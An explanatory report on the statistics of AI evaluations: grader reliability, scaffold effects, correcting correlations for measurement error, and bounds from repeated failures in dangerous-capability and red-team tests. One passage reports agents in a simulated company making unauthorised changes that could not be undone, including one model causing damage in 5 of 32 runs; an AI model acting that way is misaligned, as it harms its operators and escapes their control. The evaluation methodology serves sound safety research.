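When answers are too long to check against a key, people or another language model must grade them. Messing examined AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots' answers are safe, using 141 answers and three AI graders. Differences in how strict the graders were overall accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

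Collecting more answers wouldn't have reduced the largest part of the noise. Messing projects that using three graders and three prompts, rather than one of each, would lower the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times would lower it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. A grader that is equally lenient towards every model raises all the scores without changing their order, but one that favours a particular model's style can distort the ranking, and a longer test won't reveal this.

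Human experts don't necessarily agree better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbots' answers to people with mental-health problems. The reliability of one expert's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the aspect of the answer being judged. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised this to 0.223–0.556. Reliability was lowest for how well the answers handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which is directly relevant to safety. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take ten experts for the most reliably rated aspect and 42 for the least. These figures describe how well the ratings distinguish single answers. A model's average over hundreds of answers would be steadier, provided the same experts graded every model.

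Some reliability statistics do not measure the grader's accuracy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies a common measure of a test's internal consistency to the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model used as a grader. The coefficient was 0.52 both for these verdicts and for a set with no grading errors. It reflected the answers in the test, so even a perfect grader could not have improved it. Checking a sample of marks by hand is more direct. One such check in *Beyond Gain* found that, of the full marks from an AI grader that could be verified, 9 per cent lacked support, and that two of 20 zero marks were wrong.

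### The tools around the model

A model working as an agent needs software, often called a scaffold, that passes it instructions and carries out its commands. The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two specialised coding models, each at its recommended temperature, with a minimal scaffold they wrote and with R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one.

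| Model | Minimal scaffold | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with the minimal scaffold but by only half a point with R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview was trained with. Each score is averaged over ten runs on 500 tasks, and the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the difference between the two leads. More runs would measure each lead more precisely but wouldn't reconcile them.

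Scores can be highly reliable and still reflect something other than the model's ability. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) proposes calculating what share of the variance in scores comes from differences between configurations and what share comes from rerunning them. If the first share is large, the configurations do differ, but the cause may be the tools or how well they suit the model.

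### Scores pooled over many benchmarks

Errors on separate benchmarks partly cancel, so a score pooled over many benchmarks can be precise even when each one is noisy. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models, in order to measure how fast AI prices were falling. The median standard error was 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth. Zhu had expected the estimates to be least precise for the strongest models, because they come close to full marks on many tests.

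The main reason is that companies and independent testers run the leading models on more benchmarks. An estimate with a typical standard error has a reliability above 0.9 by the formula Zhu uses to allow for error, even among models released in the same month. This is good evidence that pooled scores can separate current models, but it covers only general capability.

A ranking of models can be precise even when the estimated distances between them are wrong. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.998. Yet the estimated rate of price decline fell by more than half in two of the three versions of the analysis, because that rate depends on how far apart the models are. An evaluator would have the same problem when estimating how much further an attack gets for each extra ten points of skill.

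The precision also does not carry over to a narrow skill. Zhu also ranked models by their answers to individual questions within five benchmarks. These rankings typically correlated with the pooled one at about 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098, which could reflect either a separate ability or noise. The evaluator may well have a precise general score and an imprecise skill score, which together make general ability look like the real prerequisite.

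### Reliability across models

Published coefficients can mislead an evaluator who doesn't check what they compare. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two AI search agents 64 times on GAIA, a test of research and tool use. On its 26 hardest questions, an agent based on GPT-4o averaged 6.6 per cent with a reliability of 0.30, and one based on GPT-5 averaged 44.2 per cent with 0.63. They interpret the higher reliability as a sign that the improvement is real. But their coefficient compares questions, and it is low for GPT-4o partly because that agent failed nearly all of them. From the same figures, the score on a single run would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for GPT-5. The agent with the higher reliability therefore has the noisier score. (The improvement is certainly real, since it is 38 points.)

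*ClawsBench* (2026), a set of 44 office tasks that tests agents' ability and safety, is closer to the small tests that evaluators use for dangerous capabilities. Its developers ran one agent 30 times on 40 of the tasks and calculated how reliability rose with the number of runs. They used five runs in the main study to limit the cost. Their reliability coefficient also compares tasks rather than agents, so it can't show whether 44 tasks are enough to rank agents.

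Reliability coefficients calculated across models are hard to find. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports values between 0.93 and 0.97, but for a questionnaire in which models describe their own behaviour, not a capability test. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own knowledge, reports 0.56 for the total score on five tasks. That figure comes from only eight models, and it is lowered by combining tasks meant to measure different things. None of these studies gives a coefficient across models for a test of a dangerous capability.

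Suppose current models' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the evaluator's example, and their scores vary between runs as much as they do on SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, that noise alone would limit reliability to roughly 0.94 for a test of 500 tasks, 0.62 for 50 tasks and 0.24 for ten. Wang notes that leading tests of agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, has fewer than 100.

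The evaluator could estimate the reliability of her test by having two people each write half of the tasks. She would give both halves to all twenty models, using a different prompt for each half, and correlate the scores. She should also use a different scaffold for each half, because a shared one would make the test look more reliable than it is. With only twenty models, the estimate would be rough. If the halves correlated at 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77.

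## Can the shrinkage be corrected?

Once the evaluator has estimated the reliability of both her tests, she can try to undo the shrinkage by turning Spearman's formula around:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test X × reliability of test Y)

Her seventeen-task skill test has a reliability of 0.3, the simulated attack has a reliability of 0.7, and their scores correlate at 0.275. Dividing 0.275 by the square root of 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.458, gives 0.6, the true correlation. Statisticians call this correction disattenuation. It works here because all three inputs are exact, but a real evaluator has to estimate them from twenty models.

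### A small denominator

The table keeps the observed correlation at 0.275 and the attack's reliability at 0.7, and changes only her estimate of the skill test's reliability.

| Estimated reliability of the skill test | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 1.47 |
| 0.01 | 3.29 |
| 0 or below | Cannot be calculated |

Estimates this low would be common. If she split the skill test into halves and compared them across twenty models, the halves would fail to correlate positively about 23 per cent of the time, leaving her with no corrected value. In another 8 per cent of cases, the corrected value would exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

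The observed correlation is uncertain too, and dividing it by 0.458 more than doubles its margin of error. Even if she knew both reliabilities exactly, her 95 per cent interval for the true correlation would run from −0.42 to 1.40.

Much larger studies have the same problem. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated 200 people taking two tasks like the Stroop, with 100 trials per condition. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1.

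Researchers often take a reliability from someone else's study and treat it as exact. In *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, Moss (2026) tested this practice in simulations with a true correlation of 0.9, reliabilities of 0.6 and more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce. The usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true correlation only 52 to 82 per cent of the time. Moss's intervals, which allow for error in the reliabilities, contained it 87 to 92 per cent of the time. His formula is a large-sample approximation, and his smallest simulated samples had 100 people, so it may do worse with twenty models.

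### Why the expected error is infinite

Li and Ni tried the correction on CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled pictures in 100 classes. They gave each picture two scores for how hard it is for an image-recognition network to classify. One measures the network's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right label fluctuates. Both scores depend on the random seed used in training, so Li and Ni averaged each over two seeds. They then correlated the two scores across the roughly 500 pictures in each class and applied Spearman's correction. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000.

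Reliabilities near zero are only part of the explanation, because only three classes failed a lenient test of whether both reliabilities were above zero. The two scores also came from the same training runs and so shared some random error, which probably raised many of the correlations before the correction enlarged them. Li and Ni present the 70 classes as an illustration of the failure, not as estimates.

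Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, stays infinite even if the correlation is calculated from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another. Separate seeds make the numerator independent of the denominator, but the denominator can still be close to zero. The proof requires only that the probability of an estimated reliability falling in any small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is then about a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but the squared corrected correlation is about ten times as large, so both intervals add about the same amount to the average error. There are infinitely many such intervals closer to zero, so the total has no limit.

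The result matters less in large samples of reliable scores, where an estimate near zero is extremely unlikely. A researcher can also make the error finite by cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1, but this works poorly when reliability is low. In simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, it gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

### A rule for when to correct

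Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then correcting cautiously. An evaluator would follow these steps:

1. Score every model at least twice on each test. If possible, use different repetitions for the correlation and for the reliabilities.
2. Estimate each test's reliability as 1 − W ÷ B. W measures how much one model's repeated scores disagree. B measures how much the models' averages differ, on a scale that would make it equal to W on average if only luck separated the models.
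3. Use an F-test at the 10 per cent level to check whether B exceeds W by more than luck would explain. If either test of ability fails this check, report the uncorrected correlation and label it "declined".
4. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, set high enough that the true reliability lies below it in 90 per cent of studies.
5. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut any result beyond 1 or −1 back to that limit.

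The rule tends to correct too little because upper bounds make the denominator larger. With twenty models and two sets of scores per test, an estimated reliability must exceed roughly 0.45 to pass step 3. The evaluator's skill test, which has a true reliability of 0.3, would fail about seven times in ten. Even when both tests pass, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most 1.44 in a study of this size. Her 0.275 could therefore rise only to 0.40, since reaching 0.6 would require a factor of 2.18.

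Li and Ni's simulations show the same pattern. The true correlation in this table is 0.4, and both measures have a reliability of 0.2 after three repetitions.

| Units | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, with the rule | Runs left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, the typical error falls from about 0.32 to 0.22. With 20 units, the rule prevents absurd results but almost never improves the estimate. It also helps little when the true correlation is high. At a true correlation of 0.8 with 50 units, it lowered the mean squared error only from 0.43 to 0.42, while a method that sets a minimum value for the reliabilities reached 0.29. But at a true correlation of 0.4, that method's error was 0.22, nearly twice the error of the uncorrected correlation.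 An evaluator would therefore need to know roughly how strong the true correlation is to choose the better method of estimating it.

The error rates in steps 3 and 4 assume that true scores and errors follow bell curves and that luck affects every unit equally. In simulations, extreme errors hardly changed the results, but unequal luck was more of a problem. When the amount of luck depended strongly on the score, bounds meant to cover the true reliability 90 per cent of the time did so only 79 to 84 per cent of the time. Unequal luck is likely in AI evaluations, because middling scores vary more than high ones. For such cases, Li and Ni calculate a second bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two. They don't report how accurate the corrected correlations then are.

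### Errors that two tests share

Every version of the correction so far assumes that luck on one test is independent of luck on the other. In the earlier example, a server fault during both tests raised the observed correlation from 0.275 to 0.44. Correcting 0.44 gives 0.96, so two abilities with a true correlation of 0.6 would look almost identical. If the abilities were unrelated, the same fault would produce an observed correlation of 0.17, and the correction would raise it to 0.36. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the true correlation is at least as strong as the observed one.

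Li and Ni measured this kind of sharing in their picture scores and found that the errors correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation with two seeds, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. They avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different seeds and estimating the reliabilities from two further seeds. Across all 50,000 training pictures, the correlation was 0.64, and their rule corrected it to 0.88. The plain formula gave 0.89 to 0.98 when they assigned the seeds differently. Nobody knows the true value, but with this many pictures the correction at least gives similar answers each time.

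An evaluator can do the same by running the skill test and the attack on different days and servers. If she has two independent sets of scores for each, she can also combine all four correlations between the skill scores and the attack scores, so that the result doesn't depend on how she pairs the sets. Csárdi and colleagues did this with two mRNA and two protein measurements. Saccenti and colleagues give a formula that subtracts the shared part of the error, but the user must already know how large that part is.

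Separate runs won't remove everything the tests share. If both tests use the same scaffold and it suits some models better than others, the corrected correlation will partly reflect the advantage it gives them.

The size of the correction depends on how reliability is estimated. *Theory Testing and Measurement Error* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1999) recommends correlating two versions of a test taken on two occasions, because that captures luck with the questions as well as luck on the day. Rerunning the same tasks overstates reliability, so the correction is too small. Agreement between graders can overstate it much more. In the paper's example, two people who score the same answers agree at 0.70, while the test's full reliability could be 0.30 or less.

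Researchers can also correct too much. The halves of the evaluator's skill test would correlate at about 0.18 on average, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.3 for the full test. If she forgot that step and used the half-test figure in the correction, her corrected correlation would be 0.78 instead of 0.6.

### Latent-variable models

Researchers with several tests of each ability can use a latent-variable model, which estimates the abilities and the noise together. It treats each score as an unobserved ability, weighted by how strongly the test reflects it, plus an error specific to that test. If three tests have nothing in common except one skill, their correlations determine how reliably each measures it:

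reliability of test 1 = r₁₂ × r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. If r₁₂ is 0.4 and both r₁₃ and r₂₃ are 0.3, test 1 has a reliability of 0.4. The main advantage over rerunning a single test is that anything peculiar to one test counts as error, even if it recurs whenever a model takes that test.

The method needs many models because the formula divides by r₂₃, which is imprecise when there are few. With twenty models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one of zero. With two skills and three tests of each, the evaluator would have to estimate 13 quantities (six weights, six error variances and the correlation between the skills) from the scores of twenty models.

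Moss prefers latent-variable models to his own formula when the raw data are available. An evaluator usually has the raw data, because she knows which tasks each model passed. Item response models, a related family, use those results to estimate both task difficulty and test-taker ability. They can allow for luck that varies with ability, whereas Spearman's formula uses only the average luck. *Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data via psychometric modeling* (2024) describes a procedure of this kind for rating-scale scores, where human raters add their own error.

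Better models don't necessarily give precise estimates. Rouder and colleagues had hoped to show that a model of every individual trial would recover the true correlations between tasks. With 200 people and a true correlation of 0.2, its estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58, and its typical error of 0.17 was no smaller than that of Spearman's correction. With six tasks, it was much more accurate than the correction, with a typical error of 0.19 compared with 0.59. Its 95 per cent intervals were also fairly reliable, containing the true value in 89 per cent of runs. But when they applied the model to real data from more than 200 people, most of the intervals were too wide for firm conclusions.

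### Does the correction reveal a link between abilities?

Schmidt and Hunter argue that researchers can't test theories accurately without correcting for measurement error. They imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people to measure how closely perceptual speed and general mental ability are related. One uses tests with a reliability of 0.9 and finds a correlation of 0.45. The other uses shorter tests with a reliability of 0.6 and finds 0.30. Correcting for measurement error gives 0.50 in both cases, so the researchers' apparent disagreement about human abilities comes only from the length of their tests.

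A corrected correlation above 1 is ordinary sampling error, and if two tests measure the same ability, about half of all corrected values should exceed 1. Better tests reduce the bias but never remove it. Even two tests that each have a respectable reliability of 0.7 lower a correlation by 30 per cent. The correction widens the margin of error, but researchers can average away random error over many studies, while uncorrected bias would remain.

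They also describe a study of two jobs in the petroleum industry in which verbal, spatial and quantitative aptitudes seemed to help predict job performance even after allowing for general mental ability. When Schmidt, Hunter and a colleague corrected the correlations before running the regression, the contribution of the specific aptitudes fell to zero. Noise had inflated that contribution, whereas in the evaluator's regression it inflates the contribution of general ability. She can't tell which way an uncorrected regression is biased without knowing how reliable each score is.

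Borsboom and Mellenbergh, in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002), object that the correction gives correlations between true scores on particular tests, not between abilities. The corrected figure describes a link between two abilities only if the tests are valid measures of them, and a test's reliability doesn't establish its validity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that the classical theory of test scores is poorly suited to detecting whether a test measures one thing or several. They don't object to allowing for measurement error, but want researchers to do it with modern test models.

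*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) reports that hundreds of early studies found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 between intelligence test scores and job performance. Corrections for unreliable ratings and for the narrow range of people tested raised these to about 0.5, although reliabilities were available for only a minority of the studies. Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings. In one study of salespeople that the paper cites, general ability correlated at 0.40 with the ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. Correcting for noise in the ratings would raise the 0.40 further, but it wouldn't show whether supervisors were rating performance or something else.

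In the evaluator's case, Schmidt and Hunter are right that 0.275 is a misleading estimate of how closely the skill and the attack are related. But they reduce the wider margin of error by averaging studies, which requires new samples. Psychologists can recruit more people, but a second evaluator this year would have to test largely the same twenty models, so averaging the two studies would remove little of the error that comes from testing so few models.

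Related models further reduce the effective sample size. Suppose she finds thirty models in six families of five, and the models in each family share training data or a base model. If scores within a family correlate at 0.5 on each test, a standard approximation implies that the thirty models provide about as much evidence on whether the two tests are linked as fifteen independent models would.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh's objection would hold even with a thousand models. If the skill test and the attack both require commands in an unusual format, models that handle the format well will have high true scores on both. The correction would then increase a correlation that partly reflects formatting skill. Schmidt and Hunter offer a partial answer by defining an ability as whatever several independently written tests have in common and treating the rest as error. The evaluator would then need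 skill tests with different authors and formats, as she would for a latent-variable model. But a weakness common to all the tests, such as poor elicitation, would still look like part of the ability.

### When to report "undetermined"

The evaluator should report the link as undetermined if either test's reliability, measured across the models she is comparing, can't be distinguished from zero. She should do the same if she could measure the correlation only within a single run or scaffold, or if the interval around the corrected value includes both a negligible link and a strong one. With her present tests and twenty models, the interval runs from −0.42 to 1.40, which includes both, so she should report the link as undetermined.

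She can still publish the uncorrected correlation, along with the number of models, the estimated reliabilities and how she obtained them, so that others can combine her figures with theirs. A corrected correlation on its own looks more informative than it is. According to Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, it is unsuited to significance tests and is no substitute for precise measurement. Dividing by a known reliability enlarges the estimate and its margin of error by the same factor, so it adds no evidence that a link exists.

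"Undetermined" leaves open whether the skill and the attack are related, so it gives her no reason to take the skill off her list. Improving the tests would help her more than any correction. With perfect tests and the same twenty models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have an interval from about 0.21 to 0.82. That would be good evidence of a link, but it wouldn't show that the attack requires the skill.

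## What does a low score show about one model?

The evaluator's colleague has one model to assess. He accepts that the skill is a prerequisite and wants to know whether this model lacks it. He isn't correlating scores across models, so attenuation doesn't affect him, and random error doesn't bias one model's average score. But he compares a single score with a pass mark, and a bad run can put a capable model below it.

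### Scores near a pass mark

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between a score and the true score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. One minus the reliability is the share of their variance that comes from luck, and the formula converts that share into points.

Suppose a test's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a model counts as having the skill if it scores at least 50. The table gives the chance that a model with the skill scores below 50, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

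| Reliability | SEM | True score 55 | True score 60 | True score 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 27% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 23% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 15% | 1.8% | Under 0.1% |

A model whose ability is just above the pass mark will often fail a good test by chance, but a model far above it is safe even on a mediocre test. *Making students' marks fair*, a paper on medical exams, likewise points out that error in a pass/fail exam affects only candidates near the pass mark.

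Exams that meet the usual standards still misclassify many candidates. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates sitting an exam with a reliability of 0.9. On the first attempt 1,565 passed, but 458 of them failed an identical second exam, and 471 others passed only the second time.

A test's reliability depends on which other models took it, so anyone judging one model's score should also ask for the test's standard error of measurement (SEM). When Tighe and colleagues kept only the candidates who had passed the first time, the reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.70, but the SEM stayed at about 3 points.

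The table starts from a known true score, but the colleague knows only the observed one. To estimate the true score, he also needs to know how well similar models do. Suppose they average 60 on this test, with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.5, and his model scores 45. A score that far below average is probably due partly to bad luck, so the best estimate of the true score is halfway back to the average, at 52.5. The typical error of this estimate is 7.5 points, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that the true score is at least 50, so the model probably has the skill even though it failed the test. With a reliability of 0.9, the chance would be 22 per cent. If the reliability were still 0.5 but similar models averaged 40, it would be 16 per cent.

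Examiners sometimes allow for luck by moving the pass mark. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are ‘Deployment Ready’ Using Standard Setting* describes an exam whose organisers lowered the pass mark by one SEM because some people who narrowly failed might be safe to deploy with extra supervision. The colleague could do the same and accept seven passes out of ten instead of eight. A model with a true score of 86 would then fail about 4 per cent of the time instead of 15, but a model with a true score of only 50 would pass 17 per cent of the time instead of 5. The lower mark is better if missing a dangerous model is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. But Tavakol and O'Brien (2022), in *Psychometrics for physicians*, advise against this adjustment when the SEM is large, because a large SEM suggests a problem with the test itself.

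### What zero successes rule out

Tavakol and O'Brien also warn that the SEM works poorly for extreme scores. If a model fails all ten tasks, the error calculated from its success rate is √(0 × 1 ÷ 10), or zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain.

A better approach is to ask how high the success rate could be. A model with a success rate of π fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

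upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 failures, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for early drug trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects.

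Whether a success rate of 26 per cent matters depends on how often an attacker can try. By the same formula, a model with that rate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who has seen ten failures therefore can't rule out a model that would very probably succeed for an attacker with ten attempts. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance, she would have to rule out any success rate above about 0.5 per cent, which takes roughly 580 failures. (This assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. If each one risks detection, a low success rate is less dangerous.)

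A single test run can easily miss occasional behaviour. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) studied AI agents doing customer-service and IT work in a simulated company, and recorded when they made unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo. Across nine models, no task led to damage on every run. In 13 model-task combinations that sometimes led to damage, a single run showed no damage 80 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 58 per cent for five combinations from models that Khurdi had held back, though five are too few for a firm estimate.

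Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing any damage. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so the figures don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The study also measured harmful behaviour rather than skill, but a skill that a model shows only occasionally is just as easy to miss.

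### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Suppose the colleague has only ten tasks, so he runs each one six times, and the model fails all 60 attempts. The 5 per cent bound holds for the model's average success rate on those ten tasks. But he wants to know whether the model has the skill, which includes its performance on tasks he hasn't written. If the model either always passes or always fails a given task, the 50 repeat attempts add no information, and the bound on its success rate across the wider set of tasks remains 26 per cent.

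Many models behave much like this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It got full marks every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only some of the time on the other two.

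The usual correction depends on the correlation between attempts at the same task. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives it as:

effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m the number per task and ρ the correlation. According to Khurdi, ClawsBench measured a correlation of 0.48 between repeated runs of its office tasks. If ρ is 0.5, the colleague's 60 attempts are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Putting 17 into the formula for the upper bound gives 16 per cent, but Kaur notes that this is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. That model gives a bound of about 12 per cent, still more than twice the bound from treating all 60 attempts as independent.

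Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models on fifteen tasks, five times each. Intervals that treated the 75 attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that accounted for the repetition. The 75 attempts therefore gave about as much information as 33 independent ones.

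More runs reduce only the randomness within each task, so even if the colleague knew the exact success rate on all ten tasks, he would still be uncertain about others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. For tests of code, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot to see how much results vary, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems.

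Repeating a single task makes sense if that task is the danger. An evaluator who fears one attack on one kind of network should repeat that attack many times, because an attacker could do the same.

### Failing any one of several tests

A model that lacks any one prerequisite lacks the target capability. An evaluator who tests four prerequisites can therefore conclude that a model lacks the target capability if it fails even one test, as long as it failed because it lacks that prerequisite.

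Suppose a dangerous model has all four prerequisite skills, and each test has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing it by mistake. The model passes all four tests 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so an evaluator who clears any model that fails a test would clear this one 34 per cent of the time. With eight prerequisites, she would clear it 57 per cent of the time. Each added test is another chance for a mistaken fail, so a longer list of prerequisites can make the evaluation less cautious even though it looks more thorough.

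To keep the chance of wrongly clearing the dangerous model at 5 per cent with four tests, she would have to reduce each test's false-fail rate to about 1.3 per cent. She could instead clear a model only if it fails two different tests, which would also lower that chance to 5 per cent. But she would then usually refuse to clear a harmless model that lacks only one of the skills. It is better to repeat any failed test with new tasks and count the skill as missing only if the model fails again. If the two results are independent, each skill has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly counted as missing, and the chance of wrongly clearing the dangerous model falls to about 4 per cent.

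If one flaw, such as an unsuitable prompt, causes the false fails on all four tests, they tend to happen together. The chance of at least one false fail is then closer to 10 per cent than to 34, but retesting with the same prompt hardly reduces it.

### How much should a result change a belief?

To judge how likely the model is to have the skill, which an upper bound doesn't show, the colleague needs his initial estimate and the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safe. Multiplying the initial odds of danger by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 should barely change his estimate.

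Kaur applies this to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Suppose that 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, produce no harmful answer. Kaur compares a model that gives one in 0.1 per cent of cases with one that gives one in 0.05 per cent:

likelihood ratio = (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

An evaluator who initially thought the two were equally likely should lower her probability of the worse one only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

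The ratio is so close to 1 partly because the safer model is only half as harmful as the other. If the safer model never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59. The harm rate matters more. If the two rates were 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same 520 clean results would give a ratio of 0.07 and lower the probability from 50 to about 7 per cent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 46,000 prompts without a harmful answer to reduce the odds tenfold.

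The same calculation works for a skill. The colleague's model passed six tasks out of ten. Suppose that models with the skill pass 86 per cent of such tasks and models without it pass half. A model with the skill would then pass exactly six out of ten 3.3 per cent of the time, and a model without it 20.5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.16. If he first thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the model had the skill, this result lowers the chance to 14 per cent.

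Whether he should clear the model depends on how much worse it would be to miss a danger than to delay the model unnecessarily. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who starts from even odds and considers a missed danger a hundred times worse should clear a model only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower. On the colleague's test, that would require four passes or fewer, well below his pass mark of eight.

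The ratio of 0.16 also depends on good elicitation. If a clumsy prompt lowers the success rate of models with the skill from 86 to 66 per cent, their probability of six passes rises to 23 per cent. The ratio is then 1.13, so the low score is no longer evidence that the model lacks the skill.

To calculate a ratio, an evaluator needs to know how often models with the skill pass the test and how often models without it pass. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate by giving the same test to a positive control, a model known to have the skill. Kaur writes that nearly all laboratories fail to report this rate. In an example Kaur invented, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models. If it succeeds against 10 per cent of safe models, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. If it succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models, the ratio is 0.67.

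### Easy tests and hard tests

Failing an easy test is much better evidence that a model lacks a skill than failing a hard one, because models with the skill seldom fail easy tests. In an invented example, a model with the skill fails the easy test 5 per cent of the time, and a model without it fails 90 per cent of the time. On the hard test, those rates are 80 and 99 per cent.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of having the skill, starting from 50% |
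|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 0.06 | 5% |
| Fails the hard task | 0.81 | 45% |
| Passes the easy task | 9.5 | 90% |
| Passes the hard task | 20 | 95% |

An evaluator who wants to clear models should therefore use the easiest tasks that still require the skill.

In a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti argues for harder tests. The essay describes a sequence of biology tests, from factual questions to troubleshooting laboratory procedures and then to helping beginners in a real laboratory. Righetti argues that a model is probably safe if it fails one of these tests, but if it passes, critics can still say that making a weapon is much harder. Companies then write a more difficult test. Models might eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures, such as pausing development.

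Righetti proposes working backwards from a "gold standard" test that would convince most people. In a randomised trial, non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI model as a mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

This is compatible with preferring easy tests for clearing models, because Righetti mainly wants to know what would prove danger. A model that fails a test much easier than making a weapon is probably safe, as long as a dangerous model would almost certainly pass that test. Failure becomes weaker evidence of safety as tests get harder, because a model could fail a very difficult troubleshooting test and still help an attacker.

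The proposed trial is convincing because it closely resembles the real danger, but it would still need many participants for a negative result to be informative. If twenty people with AI mentors all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Righetti asks whether a 5 per cent success rate would be alarming enough to justify drastic action. To rule out a rate that high, 59 people with AI mentors would all have to fail.

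### The most severe danger detected

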